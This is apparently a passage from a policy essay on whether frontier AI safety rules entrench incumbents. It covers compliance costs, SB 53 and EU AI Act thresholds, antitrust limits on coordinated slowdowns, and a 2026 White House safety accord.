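The rule would cripple the smallest company, but that company could not have afforded to train a frontier model anyway. The rule would add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $5 billion a year on computing for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, and 7% to those of MiniMax, which spent $141 million. A rule of this size would therefore do little to keep companies out of the frontier, because chips cost so much more, but it could reduce the number of developers a few months behind the frontier.

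A compliance cost also deters newcomers more if they must pay it before their first sale and cannot recover it. In the earlier example of a market with one seller, a cost of 100 a year raises the price from 21.5 to 23, and an entrant as big as the incumbent is at no disadvantage. If the newcomer must instead spend the 100 up front and can never recover it, an incumbent that can match prices within a month can keep charging 55. Compulsory testing before release is closer to the second case, because a newcomer has nothing to sell while it waits for the results, whereas an established developer keeps selling its previous model.

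Whether the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act favours incumbents depends as much on its form as on its size. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. A fixed €400,000 would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns €10 million a year, but only 0.004% for one that earns €10 billion. A 17% surcharge adds the same proportion to large and small budgets, so it makes AI more expensive without favouring incumbents. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 paper by Moritz Laurer and colleagues. The EU added its duties for general-purpose models later, so the figure is a poor guide to what the Act costs a frontier developer.

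### Rules that protect the firms they bind

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. If a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each a year and brings four companies $25 million each, no customer will campaign against it, but each company can afford to lobby for it. One of Stigler's examples was the federal airline board, which had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

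Critics made the same charge against AI developers in 2026. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks had also suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its closed models from competition, according to Quartz (2026). The dispute followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that came close to the leading American models at a lower price. Amodei conceded that banning such models would protect American companies from competition, but said this had never been the goal and proposed other policies.

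Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so the motives of the rule's supporters are weak evidence of whether it is justified. When Congress ended the powers of the airline board that Stigler criticised, it kept safety certification, and many newcomers still entered. In Texas, the bond requirement did drive out small oil producers, and pollution fell partly because they left. Some entrants can compete only by leaving others to deal with the damage they cause, and the rule is meant to keep them out.

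We can therefore learn more from a rule's details than from who sponsors it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that failed. The tests would also cover automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Because the threshold depends on computing power rather than sales, a new laboratory's first frontier model would face the same tests as Anthropic's next one.

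The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would need close inspection if developers could choose among them. New York licensed garages to test car emissions, but they still passed dirty cars to keep customers.

### Where California and the European Union draw the line

Lawmakers can spare newcomers by applying a rule only above a certain size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two thresholds. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer, with its affiliates, also has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must publish its safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only these large developers face the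 law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect start-ups. Stigler's argument would instead predict a rule that burdens small firms most. But the law mostly requires disclosure, which adds little work for Anthropic because it already published a framework. Anthropic's support would be better evidence against capture if the law had required more of the company.

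The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could owe 15% of it, compared with at most 3% for a company above that threshold.

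An exemption for small firms gives careless entrants a way in, but how many can use it depends on how much a firm must spend before it sells anything. In the earlier example, a rule that makes every firm spend 5 a unit on safety leads to a price of 27.4. At that price, an exempt entrant with the same fixed cost of 900 must sell about 52 units, or 71% of the market, to break even. If the exemption ends at 20 units, such an entrant cannot use it to undercut the careful firm. But a follower that can copy the leader's work and enter for 90 would break even at about five units, well within the exemption.

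The exemptions are therefore fairly safe at the frontier, where entry is expensive, and riskier among the followers. A developer that gives its model away might never earn $500 million, however many people use it. The compute thresholds will also cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but each cut would subject more small developers to the rules.

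New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which Anthropic also supported. The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Congress had not enacted it by July. If Congress enacted the framework without setting federal duties, the main American rules on frontier developers would disappear for both incumbents and newcomers.

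### A floor that no entrant can undercut

Rules can also make competition work better. If every firm in the example has to pay for hidden safety, a careless entrant can no longer undercut a careful firm, and rivals must win customers through lower costs or better products. The threat of entry still keeps the price below half of what a careful monopolist would charge.

A common testing requirement could also end a race to release first. In the model by Choi and colleagues, when the first-mover advantage is large, both firms rush, although both would earn more if both tested first. A legal duty to test would stop either from skipping the tests, so a developer that lobbies for such a law may simply want to get out of a race it dislikes.

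Disclosure could help buyers compare developers if the disclosures are comparable. In Los Angeles, the same inspectors graded all restaurants on the same scale. California lets each large developer write its own framework, so a buyer who reads two of them learns what each company has promised but not which model is safer.

Vipra and Korinek wanted governments to keep markets open and also set quality standards. Standards like those for public utilities would protect customers who have few other sellers to turn to. But standards alone would leave the dominant firms free to buy up challengers or tie up the supply of chips, so Vipra and Korinek also wanted competition authorities to scrutinise mergers and exclusive deals. As a last resort, the authorities could split a company by function, for example by barring investors in a frontier developer from also investing in computing power. One of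 the proposed standards, interoperability, would also help entrants, because customers can switch more easily when different models work with the same software.

The pairing is still hard for regulators to carry out. Vipra and Korinek themselves warn that heavy compliance costs can entrench monopolies. A minimum standard also covers only what an inspector can check. Tests for loss of control are much less developed than restaurant kitchen inspections, so a developer could pass the required tests and still be dangerous.

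### The case for fewer developers

Some people would rather limit competition than regulate it, and Vipra and Korinek also set out the case for this view. Developers racing each other may neglect safety research, while a single responsible developer could give society more time to prepare. A small number of developers is easier to monitor. A monopolist also sells less than competing firms would, which is a benefit if each sale does some harm to outsiders.

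OpenAI committed in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, asks how companies would decide that a rival had a better-than-even chance of success, which the charter gives as a typical trigger. Two companies that stopped competing on those terms would also have to justify the arrangement to the antitrust authorities.

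The evidence that consolidation improves safety is mixed. In Gan's model of the race, two laboratories run a lower risk than three, and nineteenth-century American towns where banks had some protection from new competitors had fewer bank failures. But in Polborn's model the risk is highest with two developers, and the monopolist in the earlier example earned more by skipping hidden safety than by paying for it. Vipra and Korinek argue that a monopolist's profits could pay for faster development and that its size would help it capture its regulator. If most of the economy ran on one model, a single fault could spread everywhere at once.

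Consolidation also seems to reduce risk less than a rule would. In Gan's model, removing one of the three laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common limit on speed lowers it by 69 and leaves all three in business. Such a limit might be easier to enforce with fewer developers, which is probably the best argument for consolidation.

### Asking permission to slow down

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, and many of their staff want that option. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

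American antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between AI developers to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause looks very much like an illegal agreement between competitors. The essay applies the law on such agreements to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, since there is no agreement, and greatest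 if they sign a pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

A safety argument may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society told the US Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence. The argument had some economic merit, since price competition seems to have harmed the less visible aspects of quality in English hospitals. But the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and the court left exceptions to Congress.

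In his September essay on pacing, Amodei said that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four consumers used those statements when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They are seeking three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement, which they claim the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the risk.

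The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the strictest antitrust test they wouldn't need to. The hard part will be proving an agreement, because rivals may lawfully support the same idea in public. Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, but "working with" competitors could mean only sharing test methods. Damages may worry the companies less than a court order. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $5, the tripled damages would be $150 million, roughly a day of OpenAI's revenue.

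The law therefore encourages developers to act alone, which is legally safe but reduces risk less. When one of Gan's three laboratories alone slows to the coordinated pace, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule at that pace.

### Who would get an exemption, and for what

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration accused them of protecting their market position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

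Economics gives some support to that suspicion. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm is worth 16% more when the firms hold back together. Firms that only wanted to stop spending money on overtaking one another would also gain from an agreement. A regulator therefore cannot tell from firms' enthusiasm whether they fear a catastrophe or just dislike competing, and would have to look at the terms. An agreement about tests, with a time limit and a published trigger, is easier to defend than one about prices or release dates. An agreement that also bound or excluded newcomers would need the most scrutiny.

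A bipartisan bill that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July 2026 takes a much smaller step. It would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Congress granted a similar exemption for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Sharing a warning about an attack does not limit anyone's output, so the exemption would be hard to abuse, but it would not permit a pause.

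Felstead's 2025 paper surveys several other ways to change the law. A statute on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and can limit their liability to actual damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could make an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. The antitrust agencies could also replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines protected research partnerships only if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work, which the few frontier developers could hardly satisfy if they all took part. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidance, as the Mercatus Center noted in its response.

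Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop when its models cross a defined threshold. A company that stops because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. The law would also bind newcomers that had agreed to nothing, which no private pact or antitrust exemption can do.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as quick answers to companies that ask whether a plan is legal. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to avoid the risks, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber chose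 the panel and did not publish a count, so the replies are better evidence of what experts argue than of how common each view is.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the consumers sued, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

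1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Free Press Journal reported that the accord was described as "morally binding" (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

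The outside auditor is the most useful layer for hidden safety, but the companies need not publish the results, so customers will learn little from the audits. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops, and in Gan's model that omission matters more than the audits. If the audits led all three laboratories to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because the laboratories would also put more into capability. Making safety research more productive has the same drawback. If the laboratories learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63% at their old speed, but they would speed up and the risk would be 66%.

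A modest common limit on speed would reduce the risk more than the extra safety spending would. A rule that could delay the end of Gan's race by at most 12 months would lower the risk to 47%, with safety research still at 5%. With safety research at 25% and no cap on the delay, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. Because Gan's scenario is illustrative, the ranking of the policies is more useful than the percentages.

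The accord binds none of the companies most likely to enter or catch up. Amazon, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign, and neither did any start-up. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's view that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. If Congress later wrote those standards into law, newcomers would have to follow rules drafted by their established rivals. The rules could still be good, but someone other than the signatories would need to check whether they prevent any harm and how much they cost a small developer.
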